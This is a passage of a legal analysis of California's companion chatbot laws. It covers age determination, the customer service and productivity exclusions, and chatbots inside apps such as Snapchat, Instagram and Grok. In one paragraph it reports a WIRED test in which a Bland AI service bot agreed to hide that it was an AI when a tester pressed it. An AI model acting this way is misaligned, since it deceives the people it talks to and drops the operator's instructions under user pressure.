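A company may also bar children from one chatbot and admit them to another. The chapter then seems to apply only to the companion chatbots that children may use, because section 21812 attaches its duties to permitting a child to access "a companion chatbot". A strict reader could apply the whole chapter to all of the company's companion chatbots, because the words "allows child users" do not specify which chatbot the children must be using. A company that bars teenagers from its main product and builds another for them will have to test the new product separately.

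### Whether Anthropic negotiated its way out

Forlini wrote in her report on the bill's negotiations that Anthropic managed to "negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" on the grounds that its service is closed to under-18s. She said this in her own voice, just after quoting an OpenAI spokesperson about the companies' role in the talks.

Adam's Law does not name Anthropic or exempt it. If Claude is a companion chatbot, Anthropic has to determine its users' ages from 1 January 2027, and from 1 July it has to publish a description of how it does so. Prosecutors can sue it if it fails to do either. It also has to comply with SB 243. It avoids the expensive requirements, which are the risk assessments, child safeguards and audits, only while it keeps children out. If it opened Claude to 16-year-olds, it would have to meet all of these requirements.

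The report may still be right about how the exclusion originated. The June draft lacked it, so that draft would apparently have required an adults-only service to complete a risk assessment and undergo yearly audits. The exclusion appeared in the last two months of the session, which is consistent with a late negotiation. Such a request would have been easy to grant, since there is little reason for a child-safety bill to regulate a service with no children.

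But Character.AI also had a reason to ask, since it had announced its own ban on users under 18 eight months before the June draft. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that some duties applied to all "users", and argued that a bill on children's safety should not create new obligations for adult users (CalChamber (2026)). The final wording addresses part of that complaint, whoever drafted it.

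### Why terms of service or a ticked box may not suffice

Many websites bar children through their terms of service or a checkbox that says "I am over 18". Neither is a safe way to comply with section 21811, which sets out how an operator must determine a user's age.

The operator must start with the age signal created by the Digital Age Assurance Act. Newsom signed amendments to that Act on the same day as Adam's Law, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the amended text. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the main user's age or birth date. It then tells app developers which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. A developer must request this signal when a user downloads and launches its app.

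The developer is then deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This knowledge extends to the developer's website if the user has an account there for the same service. If Anthropic received a signal that a user was 15 and left the account open, it would be allowing a child user after determining the child's age, whatever its terms of service said.

The signal can be unreliable. *California's Digital Age Assurance Act* (2026), from the Age Verification Providers Association, points out that nobody has to verify the age entered when a phone is set up. A 15-year-old can buy a phone with cash, activate it with a prepaid SIM card and type in an adult's birth date. The association represents companies that sell age checks, so it has an interest in stricter ones, but it is right about this. California may end up rejecting a false age that a child gives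 to a chatbot app while accepting the same one from the child's phone. The best defence of this difference is that a parent often sets up a younger child's phone, whereas the child is usually alone when an app asks for an age.

Operators will often receive no age signal for a person who opens a chatbot in a web browser. The association expects websites to receive few signals in January because the web standard they need is still in early development. If the signal cannot establish a user's age, the operator has to turn to California's 2024 social media law, under which a company must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor.

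The wording of that fallback is a little odd because it directs the operator to rely on "the age determination" made under the social media law, which implies that someone has already made one. Eichen and Leong sensibly read the fallback as adopting that law's standard.

The Attorney General proposed detailed rules on this standard in May 2026. The methods they would accept, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), are:

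- biological or behavioural signals, such as an estimate of age from a face;
- verified information other than age;
- cryptographic techniques, which can confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else;
- government-issued identification;
- any method that satisfies an international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566.

Whichever method a company chooses must be reasonably effective, consistent and testable. Under the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), companies would also have to publish figures on how well their method identifies minors and take measures against circumvention. If a company found that someone was a minor, it would have to apply that finding across all points of access, so that a child turned away by the app could not use the website instead.

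The proposed rules expressly reject a ticked box or an age limit in the terms of service as proof of a user's age. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that minors can easily make a false declaration or agree to terms, with few if any meaningful checks. It cites studies showing that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms require users to be at least 13. A payment method that minors can use would not be enough either.

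An operator also could not treat an inconclusive result as proof that someone is an adult. An adults-only service would therefore have to either turn away users whose age it could not determine or treat them as children. Some of those users would be adults, so the draft also requires an appeals process. It forbids making government identification the only way to prove age, partly because some adults have none.

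These rules are not final. The California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments in late November 2026, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law, which checks that state agencies have followed the required procedure, then has 30 working days to review the rules. A review of that length would run past 1 January 2027, when section 21811 takes effect and by which the Attorney General is supposed to adopt the rules.

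A delay would not suspend the duty to determine ages. The social media law calls for a reasonable determination "including pursuant to" the Attorney General's rules, which suggests that the standard exists even without them. Until the rules are final, a company could argue that a ticked box was reasonable for its service, but the argument would be weak because the Attorney General has already published reasons for rejecting it.

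Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to ask for ages on devices set up before January of that year. Developers have until the same date to request age signals for many apps that people have already downloaded. An existing user of Character.AI or Claude may therefore have no age signal for months after section 21811 takes effect. A cautious operator would apply the fallback standard to those users straight away.

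### When a child gets past a sound check

Suppose a 16-year-old gives a false birth date when setting up a phone, then downloads Character.AI. The company requests the signal, receives "18 or over" and admits the user. A child is now using a companion chatbot without any of the safeguards in Adam's Law. Has the company become an operator that "allows child users"?

A company that prohibits children probably doesn't "allow" a child to use its service when the method the law prescribes wrongly identifies that child as an adult. To allow something usually means to permit it, or at least to know about it and do nothing. The amended Digital Age Assurance Act also protects a developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply from liability for an erroneous signal. (The enacted version includes this protection, which the Age Verification Providers Association complained in June was missing.) A separate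 provision on shared devices, such as a parent's tablet, offers weaker protection against a claim under Adam's Law, because it only rules out liability under the Act itself when someone other than the main user is using the device.

The same result should follow when a child gets past a sound age check on a website. The proposed rules would require reasonable effectiveness and published accuracy figures, which would be pointless if a single mistake put a company in breach. If one undetected child made the whole chapter apply, no large service could rely on the exclusion, because none can be certain that it has no child users.

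Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, a developer with clear and convincing internal information about a user's age must use that information instead of the age signal. The Act then deems it to know the user's real age range. The Act's examples are ages that an account holder has supplied, but it doesn't limit the information to those. Companion chatbots are unusual because people tell them so much about their lives. A single mention of homework proves little, since adults study too, but it is stronger evidence if a user repeatedly says she is 15 or her mother writes in to complain.

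If the company then leaves the account open, it is allowing a child user. It would have to provide safeguards for the child and complete a risk assessment that was due before it released the chatbot. The obvious way to avoid these duties is to close the account promptly.

It is less clear how hard a company has to look for signs that a user is underage. The Act forbids a company to wilfully disregard information it has, but does not require it to search its users' conversations for such signs. The Age Verification Providers Association argues that this rewards companies that choose not to look, because those that monitor for underage users will collect evidence that removes the signal's protection. The proposed rules for the fallback standard are somewhat stricter. They would require a determination to be reasonable given everything the company knows about the user at the time, including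 any inferences it draws for marketing. For example, a company that had marked someone as a likely teenager to choose content for them could not also treat that person as an adult.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) finds that no single age signal is sufficient on its own. It adds that minors may have more motive to evade a check that blocks them entirely than one that only gives them safer settings. Adam's Law gives companies a financial reason to block children entirely, because doing so spares them the assessments and audits. Children who get past the block will have only the protections that SB 243 gives users of every age.

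### When an operator treats everyone as a child

Under section 21811(b), an operator that does not determine users' ages must give every user the child safeguards in section 21812(d) and the privacy and advertising protections in section 21813. It must also keep the default settings, such as the time limits, in place unless it has actual knowledge that a user is not a child. Section 21811(b) does not mention the risk assessment, the audit, the child safety policy or the duty to keep records of conversations about self-harm.

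A company that runs a chatbot on a website, asks nobody's age and applies the child settings to everyone has quite a good literal argument that it owes no risk assessment or audit. Those duties fall on an operator who allows child users "once age has been determined", and this company has determined nobody's age. Section 21811(b) lists what it must do instead, and courts often infer that a legislature meant to leave out what it did not list. Exempting the company would at least make sense, because limiting every adult to two hours a day is a heavy burden for any chatbot business.

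The opposing argument is that section 21811(b) lists protections the operator must apply "to all users". An audit can't be applied to a user the way a time limit or a crisis referral can, so the drafters had no reason to mention audits there, even if they expected every such operator to commission one. The words "once age has been determined" may also have a narrower purpose. The drafters may have meant them to protect services that check ages and exclude children, without considering companies that skip the check and let everyone in.

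The section on child safety policies gives this reading a little support. A policy must explain how the operator complies with section 21811, including its method for identifying likely children, "if applicable". That phrase could cover an operator that has no such method because it treats everyone as a child, which would imply that the operator must still publish a policy. But the phrase could equally refer to something else.

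A court would also dislike how the literal reading limits children's right to sue. If the company is not an "operator" under section 21812, it owes the child safeguards only through section 21811(b). Its failure to provide a crisis protocol would then arguably breach section 21811, but an injured child can sue only over breaches of section 21812(d). Children on a service that never asked their age would lose a right that children on other services have. It is hard to believe that legislators intended this in a law named after a boy who died. When the Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced the bill's passage, it listed age assurance, risk assessments and audits as "mandatory" and did not suggest that an operator could avoid the last two by skipping the first.

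The question may never arise for many apps, because the Digital Age Assurance Act requires a developer to request the age signal even if it has chosen to treat everyone as a child. Once signals show that some users are under 18, the developer is deemed to know it. The developer could argue that it learned their ages under that Act, not "pursuant to Section 21811", but section 21811 names the Act as its main method of determining age. The question therefore mostly concerns services that people reach through a browser and users whose devices send no signal.

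A court would probably require the risk assessment and the audit, though the literal reading is strong enough that a company might well litigate it. A dispute is likely to arise first over the assessment, because it becomes compulsory on 1 July 2027 for new and substantially modified chatbots, well before the first audits are due.

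## Customer service bots and productivity tools

Adam's Law and SB 243 probably don't apply to a bank's chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts, even if many of its users are teenagers, because the first exclusion in section 22601 takes such bots out of the definition of a companion chatbot. For a company, qualifying for this exclusion is better than closing a service to children, which still leaves it with the duties to determine users' ages and comply with SB 243. But the exclusion depends on the word "only", and many commercial bots do more than one job.

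### The five excluded uses

Section 22601(b)(2)(A) excludes a bot "that is used only for" any of five purposes. In the text at LegiScan, they are:

- "customer service", such as answering questions about orders, refunds and accounts;
- "a business' operational purposes", such as booking appointments or processing invoices;
- "productivity and analysis related to source information", such as summarising a report or finding errors in a spreadsheet;
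- "internal research", such as searching a law firm's own files;
- "technical assistance", such as help with a faulty router.

The statute does not define these terms, so the examples rely on their ordinary meaning. The list uses "or", so a bot that handles both refunds and faulty routers should qualify.

Two of the five exceptions could exclude the chatbots the law is meant to cover if a court read them loosely. Every commercial chatbot, including Replika, serves its owner's business in some sense, so "operational purposes" has to mean something like the routine work of running a business, and cannot include making money from conversation itself.

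"Productivity" can be read just as broadly. Its only limit is the phrase "related to source information", which presumably refers to material that the user or the provider supplies. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, a law firm's note to clients, shortens the wording to "productivity tools", which drops the limit. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) keeps it, describing productivity or analysis "based on source information". Under this closer paraphrase, turning a CV into a cover letter would qualify, but an open-ended conversation about whether to change careers might not.

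The draft of 3 July 2025 excluded only customer service bots, and legislators had added the other four uses by the final amendments of 4 September. The Tech Oversight Project then withdrew its support, partly over "industry-friendly exemptions", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). It gave video games and smart speakers as examples. This is weak evidence that critics did not expect the longer list of business uses to exempt the chatbots that children confide in.

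### Whether a service bot meets a social need

The exclusion matters only for bots that would otherwise count as companion chatbots, and many service bots would not. Perkins Coie reads the definition as leaving out any chatbot that does not sustain a relationship or cannot engage the user emotionally or socially.

The best support for this view is a July 2025 analysis of SB 243 by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet had asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would be meeting a social need. The staff cited Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are the drive to belong, which people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. They wrote that a mock-interview tool would not typically amount to such a relationship. A bot that tracks parcels is even less like one. The staff's analysis deserves more weight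 on this point than the 2026 analyses because it is part of SB 243's own history, and the main clause of the definition already had its present wording.

In July 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that SB 243's concept of a companion chatbot could cover tools for tutoring, mock interviews and customer service (CCIA, 2025). The warning about customer service was overstated, since the draft already excluded bots used only for that purpose.

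The group explained its reasoning the next month in a letter about AB 1064, a chatbot bill with a similar definition that Newsom later vetoed. CCIA (2025) gave the example of a technical support bot. The bot has a name and a helpful manner, so it has anthropomorphic features. It looks up the earlier conversation when a customer comes back, so it sustains a relationship. The letter also cited a theory that lists affection, "behavioral confirmation" and status as social needs. Politeness might count as affection, and telling a customer that he had followed the right steps might count as confirmation.

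On that theory, a courteous cash machine comes close to meeting a social need. A court would more likely follow the committee's staff, because CCIA's reading would leave the words "social needs" with almost nothing to exclude. (CCIA was opposing the bill, so it had every reason to make the definition look absurd.)

However, the staff note research showing that even bots for ordering coffee can create emotional connections with users. That research concerned consumers' relationships with brands, and fondness for a coffee company is not the same as a sense of belonging. More importantly, the staff would cover a chatbot "designed or used in a way" that begins to fulfil emotional needs. In their view, a service bot could therefore become a companion chatbot through use.

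### What "used only" refers to

Without the word "only", a companion app could escape both laws by adding a help desk. Some official summaries omit that word. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2026 that the definition excludes chatbots "used for customer service, internal productivity" and other purposes, while the Senate Judiciary Committee kept "used only". A company that relied on the Assembly committee's summary might think any bot with a service function was exempt.

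It is harder to determine whose use counts. The phrase could refer to the provider's purpose, the bot's technical limits or what people do with it, and each reading requires different evidence.

| What "used only" could refer to | Evidence that would prove it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's purpose | Design documents, the bot's written instructions, marketing, contracts | A company could exempt almost any chatbot by calling it a service tool |
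| The bot's technical limits | Topic filters, and test conversations that try to draw the bot off its subject | The exclusion contains no word such as "cannot" |
| What users do | Conversation logs, complaints, the share of chats on other subjects | One lonely customer could change the bot's legal status |

The list favours a test based on the provider's purpose, because "internal research" and "a business' operational purposes" describe what an organisation uses a bot for, whatever the user has in mind. But the words "is used" refer to how the bot is actually used, which the company's intentions don't determine. Adam's Law sets out a provider-based test more clearly in its workplace exclusion, which depends on an entity "making a companion chatbot available exclusively to" its own personnel. This contrast slightly supports the actual-use reading, but the two provisions date from different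 years.

The text gives the least support to a test based purely on technical limits. The next paragraph of section 22601, on video games, requires a bot that is "limited to replies related to the video game" and "cannot discuss" certain topics. The drafters presumably meant something different by "used only" in the exclusion for service bots. A service bot should therefore not lose the exclusion just because a determined user could get it to talk about something else.

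Under the most workable reading, which combines purpose and use, a court would judge what the business offers the bot for by its conduct as well as its documents. If a few customers go off topic and the bot steers them back, it is still a customer service bot. If it is clear from the logs that customers confide in the bot every day and the company lets it keep answering them, a policy document about customer service will not help the company much. Test conversations would matter as evidence of how seriously the company took its stated purpose.

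The company would probably have to prove that the exclusion applies, since a party relying on a statutory exception generally bears that burden. Courts also tend to read exceptions to protective laws narrowly. The company would have little precedent to cite. TechNet (2026) noted in January that SB 243 had not yet been enforced or interpreted by regulators, and the Legislature did not change the exclusion's wording when it passed Adam's Law.

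### A bank, a retailer and a document editor

A bank's bot that answers only questions about accounts, cards and payments probably falls outside the definition of a companion chatbot, because it could not offer anything like friendship. If it is what the committee's staff call a rule-based bot, which scans messages for keywords and returns stored answers, it may not even give "adaptive" responses. A version built on a large language model would give them, and it might also have a name and remember that a customer lost a card last week, but it still could not offer anything like friendship. If a court disagreed, the exclusion for customer service bots would apply on all three readings, because the bank provides the bot for customer service, the bot can do nothing else, and customers use it for that purpose.

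If a customer in debt tells a bank's customer service bot that he wants to die, the bank can safely have the bot reply with the number of a crisis line. A single referral does not make the bot a companion, and it would be perverse for a court to penalise the bank for a referral under laws that require companion chatbot operators to make them. Long, comforting conversations every night, however, could make the bot a companion.

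Suppose a clothing retailer gives its bot a name and a chatty personality, and lets it remember customers between visits. If a customer says she is lonely, whether the bot meets the definition depends on how it answers. If it offers a sentence of sympathy and returns to the subject of coats, as a polite shop assistant would, it probably doesn't. If it asks what is wrong, keeps the conversation going and raises the subject again the following week, it has human-like traits, sustains a relationship and arguably meets a social need. It would then probably be a companion chatbot, unless the exclusion applied.

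Memory alone should not disqualify the retailer's bot from the exclusion. The statute does not require a single interaction, although Bass, Berry & Sims describe the excluded service bots as "single-interaction" chatbots. Good customer service also often requires knowing about an earlier complaint. The talk about loneliness is the problem. The retailer could argue that warmth is part of good service, which plausibly explains the bot's tone but not a long conversation unrelated to clothes. It could add that friendly chats keep customers loyal and so serve its "operational purposes", but Replika would also be exempt under that reasoning.

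The retailer would have a stronger case if the model had produced these replies unprompted and the company had stopped them once it noticed. In this example the retailer chose them, so it would probably lose even under the purpose-based reading. It would then have to put a two-hour daily limit on its shopping bot unless it determined customers' ages and kept children out, and SB 243's duties would apply regardless of age. Few retailers would accept these requirements to keep the bot's personality.

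The assistant in a document editor is the hardest of the three to classify. It summarises files and answers questions about them, which closely matches "productivity and analysis related to source information", but it will also chat about anything else. If it remembers users and can discuss personal matters such as a break-up, it meets the definition for the same reasons as ChatGPT. If it remembers nothing between conversations, whether it meets the definition depends on the unsettled meaning of "including by".

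The company built the assistant for work on documents, and most people probably use it that way, which favors the exclusion. But a 15-year-old could also open a blank page and talk to it all evening, a use unrelated to source information. Because of the word "only", being mainly a productivity tool is not enough, so the exclusion probably stops applying once personal use is more than occasional. The company could regain the exclusion by limiting the assistant to the open file.

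Even that restriction has a gap, because a teenager could paste in her diary and ask what the assistant thinks of it. Her diary is source information and the reply is a kind of analysis, so on a literal reading the exclusion still applies. If she did this every night and the assistant responded as a confidant would, a court would have good reason to say that the use was no longer productivity or analysis in any ordinary sense. Filters that test only for a connection to a document will not catch this.

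### Whether ChatGPT can claim the productivity exclusion

The exclusion covers bots used "only" for purposes such as productivity, so a general assistant does not qualify just because much of its use is productive, as OpenAI's figures for teenagers suggest. People also use it for other things. Even uses that seem productive, such as looking up a fact or asking for advice, often involve no source information.

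The legislative record also suggests that the exclusion does not cover general-purpose chatbots. The committee's staff listed ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots just after describing the exclusion, so they evidently did not think it applied to them. TechNet agreed, although it would have benefited from the opposite reading. In an August 2025 letter, Padilla told colleagues that SB 243 was carefully written to include general-purpose models that people regularly use as companions, however they are marketed. The letter predates the final amendments by eight days, so it cannot settle what the longer list means, but nothing in the later analyses suggests that the amendments reversed his aim.

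According to the same letter, Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework help, and the conversations grew more personal over time. If the exclusion covered any assistant that a child first opened for schoolwork, it would cover the case Padilla was using to argue for the bill.

A narrower product built on the same model could qualify. A tool that only searches a company's manuals, or only checks code for errors, serves a listed use. What else the underlying model can do should not matter if the product is limited to that use.

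### Bots that drift beyond their purpose

A company can lose the exclusion gradually, by adding features that each look harmless. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens On Many Companies* (2025), written shortly before Newsom signed SB 243, names several kinds of commercial bot that could become companion chatbots:

- website bots that keep a profile of each user and greet them personally;
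- shopping assistants that remember preferences over several sessions;
- brand bots that check in on customers and offer encouragement;
- "financial wellness" bots that help bank customers manage stress and stay motivated.

The firm is right about the last two, which offer emotional support as part of the product. It is less convincing about the first two, because remembering a shoe size or giving a personal greeting does not come close to meeting a social need as the committee staff describes it. Law firms also have a commercial reason to describe risks broadly, and this article invites readers to contact the firm for an assessment. Still, its warning about "only" follows from the law's text, and with damages of at least $1,000 for each violation that injures someone, a cautious company might prefer not to test it in court.

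Written instructions may not be enough to keep a bot in its intended role. The July 2025 committee analysis describes a test by the magazine *WIRED* of a customer service bot from Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it agreed to hide this when the tester suggested that the patient might be uncomfortable talking to one. The test involved a rule about honesty and did not show the bot acting as a companion. But it shows why a company that relies on the exclusion should test whether users can get its bot to break its instructions, and keep the results.

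(Hiding the fact can break another law even if the bot is not a companion chatbot. A California law passed in 2018 prohibits the use of a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.)

Crowell & Moring advises companies either to limit what a bot can do or to document clearly that its primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Limiting the bot is much safer, because it produces good evidence under every reading of "used only". Documentation that calls customer service the bot's "primary" purpose could even hurt the company, because it implies that the bot has other purposes.

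## Chatbots built into Instagram, Snapchat and other apps

Snapchat has at least two chatbots. My AI, which introduces itself to users as a virtual friend, is very probably a companion chatbot. The other guides advertisers through setting up a campaign in Snapchat's Ads Manager, according to *Snapchat expands AI-powered bot assistance to all advertisers* (Hutchinson, 2026). It is almost certainly not a companion chatbot, because the exclusion for customer service and other business uses fits it well and nobody would turn to it for friendship. Both California laws apply the definition to each chatbot separately, so classifying one does not affect the other.

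### Why each chatbot counts separately

Section 22601 defines a companion chatbot as an AI "system" with certain abilities. The definition doesn't mention the company that offers the system or the app around it, so a chatbot isn't exempt just because it is a small feature of a large product. The copy of the law at Public.Law excludes a bot "that is a feature of a video game", but only under strict conditions, so the drafters had considered chatbots built into other products. They wrote no equivalent exclusion for social media, messaging or shopping apps.

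Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection evidently read the definition the same way. Their list of what companies had done to make "their companion chatbots" safer included Snap's controls on My AI and Meta's controls on the chatbots in Facebook and Instagram. *State Spotlight*, a commentary on SB 243 by the law firm Knobbe Martens, likewise advises businesses that build existing AI into their own products to check whether the result is a companion chatbot.

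Including a companion chatbot does not make all of Instagram a companion chatbot. A feed of photos and videos has no natural language interface, and it meets any social need by connecting people with each other. Most of the duties in Adam's Law therefore apply only to the chatbot. For example, the two-hour daily limit covers only the time a child spends "chatting with companion chatbots", so if a 14-year-old watched videos for three hours, none of that time would count toward the limit.

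In August 2026, Meta settled claims about social media addiction with 47 states and agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook unless a parent allows more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Videos and chatbot conversations would presumably both count toward that limit, so a teenager who spent an hour on each would reach it. The teenager would still have an hour of chatbot time left under Adam's Law, but would need a parent's permission to spend it on either app.

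SB 243 covers slightly more of the app because it defines an operator as whoever provides a "companion chatbot platform". Instagram and Snapchat probably both qualify, since a platform only has to allow users to engage with companion chatbots. Section 22604, in the text at LegiScan, requires the operator to warn "a user of its companion chatbot platform" that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Read literally, this means Instagram must warn all its users, even those who never open a chatbot. A warning on the screen where chats begin would serve the purpose equally well, though a cautious company might show it to everyone.

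Adam's Law may also restrict advertising outside the chatbot. Section 21813, in the text at GovBuddy, forbids operators from showing children "cross-context behavioral advertising", which is advertising based on what someone does on other companies' sites and apps. The neighbouring rules on selling and sharing data cover only information gathered "through the companion chatbot", but the advertising ban has no such limit. Read literally, it would stop a company that lets children use a companion chatbot from showing them such ads anywhere, including in a social media feed. A court might well confine the ban to the chatbot, since the chapter is about companion chatbots. But the literal reading would cost a social media company far more than a company that only runs a chatbot, so the ban's scope is a likely point of dispute.

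The temporary audit exemption for smaller operators also depends on the whole company, because the statute counts the operator's gross revenue, not just the chatbot's. A company of Meta's size therefore gets no delay, even for a chatbot that earns little.

### My AI

The features that matter most as evidence are persona, emotional language, voice, memory and unprompted messages, though they aren't in the definition. Persona, emotional language and voice help to show that a chatbot has anthropomorphic features, while memory and unprompted messages help to show that it can sustain a relationship.

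My AI has a persona and uses friendly language. In a review by Common Sense Media, it talked like a friend and described itself as a virtual friend who was there to chat, provide information and support users. Users can also write a bio for it. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* (2026), an article by a Dutch non-profit that is challenging Snap over My AI, notes that the chatbot sits in the chat feed and gives friendly, immediate replies. SOMI gives the hypothetical example of a 13-year-old who has fallen out with a friend, opens Snapchat and ends up telling My AI about the argument. SOMI is a campaigner, but My AI seems capable of having such a conversation.

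Snap's best counterargument would be that My AI's memory is too short to sustain a relationship. According to a 2024 version of Snap's explanation, My AI keeps the messages it exchanges with a user but draws only on the previous 24 hours when it replies. But the statute sets no minimum for memory. A child who chats at four o'clock on Monday and half past three on Tuesday doesn't have to start from nothing, and could go on like that for months. Snap's argument would be reasonable if the child used My AI only at weekends, but the definition depends on what My AI is able to do, and daily use is not unusual for a messaging app.

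It is also unclear how the rule on persistent memory applies to the 24-hour window. Adam's Law defines such memory as the use of "prior conversations" in future ones, and a thread that never closes has no clear point where one conversation ends and the next begins. Snap might claim that everything within a day is one conversation, but a court would probably find that strained if the child had slept and gone to school in between.

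Snap also says it uses what people share with My AI to personalise their ads. If My AI is a companion chatbot, section 21813 will forbid most of this for children from July 2027, including for ads elsewhere in Snapchat. The main exception allows contextual ads during the chat session, based on the child's expressed interest in a product.

### Meta AI and the characters on Instagram

Meta offers two kinds of chatbot on Instagram. Meta AI is a general assistant, and the AI characters are separate personas that people can chat with one to one. (Users can make characters too, which raises the further question of who operates them.)

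Meta AI probably meets the definition for the same reasons as ChatGPT. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), a statement by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, presents it as a source of "helpful information and educational opportunities", but a stated purpose doesn't decide whether it meets the definition. Meta's later safety measures suggest that teenagers also confide in it. Since July 2026, Meta has alerted parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). The alerts shouldn't count against Meta, any more than a bank's referral to a crisis line should count against the bank, but Meta would have had little reason to build them if nobody confided in the assistant.

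The characters are a clearer case because each has a persona. In October 2025, Meta limited teenagers to characters that stuck to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies and avoided romance. A narrow subject would not exclude a character from the definition, because only the video game exclusion depends on how narrow a bot's replies are. A friendly football coach character that remembers how last Saturday's match went could be close to a mentor, and the committee's staff give mentoring as an example of a social need.

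In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its characters worldwide while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use the assistant. If both arrangements were still in place in July 2027, Meta would have to apply the child safeguards to the assistant, but the characters would probably have to meet only the requirements for an adults-only service. Meta would have to assess the risks before opening the new characters to teenagers, because that duty applies to any "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot.

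Meta's planned parental controls also treat its AI characters and its assistant differently, which Adam's Law may not allow. Mosseri and Wang promised that parents would be able to turn off a teenager's chats with characters entirely, but said that the assistant would "remain available". Section 21812 requires parental controls to include a way to disable access to a companion chatbot for children under 16. If the assistant is a companion chatbot, Meta will have to let parents turn it off for those children too. Snap already lets parents limit access to My AI.

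### Grok's companions

Grok's companions are the easiest of these products to classify. Grok is a general assistant, and the committee's staff name xAI as its provider. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reports that it gained two animated characters in July 2025, at first for paying subscribers. Ani is an anime-style woman for users to flirt with, and Rudy is a foul-mouthed red panda. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes moving avatars and voices that display emotion. A talking character that flirts has anthropomorphic features, and romance is one of the social needs the staff mention. The operator might still contest whether the characters can sustain a relationship, and a plaintiff would have to show what the characters remember from one session to the next.

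The reviewer found the companions in Grok's own iPhone app, although people often associate Grok with the social network X. SpaceXAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) name SpaceXAI LLC as Grok's provider, and the website that carries them lists "Grok on X" as a separate way to reach the assistant. If X offers only the ordinary assistant, a court would have to judge that version on its own features, as it would Meta AI on Instagram, and Ani's flirting in the iPhone app would not show how Grok behaves on X.

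The distinction matters because the law's measures against simulated romantic interest in a child would remove most of what the Ani character does. The operator could bar under-18s from Ani and still offer them the assistant with all the child safeguards.

### Search summaries, writing suggestions and image tools

Many other AI features in the same apps fall well outside the definition, which requires human-like responses and the ability to meet a social need. Instagram's photo effects "transform your photos with a single tap", according to a July 2026 press release from Meta, and involve no conversation. Hutchinson's *Snapchat adds new AI features including chat-to-song* (2026) describes a tool that turns a paying subscriber's messages into songs. A song made on request may be moving, but it does not provide company. An image editor that takes typed instructions, such as "make the sky purple",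 also falls outside the definition because it returns only a picture.

A search summary is slightly harder to classify because it answers a question in fluent sentences. If it produces one block of text and stops, it cannot sustain a relationship, and it is hard to argue that it meets a social need. If the summary has a follow-up box that opens the app's general assistant, the summary itself is still outside the definition, but a user who types in the box is talking to a chatbot that is probably inside it. Calling the whole feature "search" does not exempt the assistant.

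When a tool drafts a reply to a friend or makes an apology sound less stiff, the friend meets the user's social need and the tool only helps with the wording, though that help may save the friendship. The tool may also qualify as a productivity tool that works on source information. Its classification would change if the user could discuss the friendship with it at length, because it would then be giving the sort of support people seek from a confidant.

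In October 2026, Meta launched Waddle World, an app that offers children a "Tamagotchi-style pet raising" experience, according to *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026). A virtual pet that a child only feeds and dresses does not meet the definition, however attached the child becomes, because it has no natural language interface. If the child could talk to the pet and it answered like a person, it would have most of the features of a companion chatbot, and Meta would probably have to rely on the exclusion for video games.

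### Several chatbots under one operator

Applying the law to each chatbot separately could create a lot of paperwork. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the June draft would have required a comprehensive assessment every year for "a specific product feature". The final law requires an assessment only before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and section 21812 lets the operator complete one assessment for "a comparable set of companion chatbots". Section 21814 allows the same for audits.

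The law doesn't define "comparable", but the assessment has to cover a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" with respect to children, so it makes sense to compare chatbots on those points. Fifty Instagram characters that use the same model, memory and safety filters, and differ mainly in name and subject, look like a comparable set. Grok's ordinary assistant and Ani do not, even if they share a model, because most of the risk comes from what Ani adds. Meta AI and the Instagram characters fall in between. An operator that put them in one set would be wise to write down why the findings for the assistant also hold for a character with a personality and a backstory.

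The one-hour limit applies to a single session with "a companion chatbot", while the two-hour daily limit adds up the time spent with all "companion chatbots under the operator's control". A child could therefore talk to Meta AI for an hour and then to a character for another hour, without a break, before reaching the daily limit. Time with Meta AI on Facebook and Instagram would count towards the same daily total, so Meta would need to track it across both apps.

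Time spent with bots outside the definition, or with other companies' chatbots, doesn't count toward the two-hour daily limit. A teenager who has spent two hours with Meta AI can open Snapchat and spend two more with My AI. An operator can't give a child more time by splitting one companion into several, but the limit doesn't cap the child's total time with chatbots.

### When a homework helper becomes a companion

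Suppose a company releases a homework chatbot in its study app after July 2027 and lets children use it. The first version uses a neutral tone to explain the exercises a pupil uploads, and declines to discuss anything else. The company then adds three features, one at a time.

| Version | Companion chatbot? | Risk assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains exercises and forgets each session | Probably not | No |
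| Remembers past mistakes and topics | Probably not, while it keeps to schoolwork | No |
| Becomes Pip, a cheerful owl who asks about the pupil's day | Probably | Yes, as a new companion chatbot |
| Sends push notifications in Pip's name | Yes, if the previous version was | Probably, as a substantial modification |

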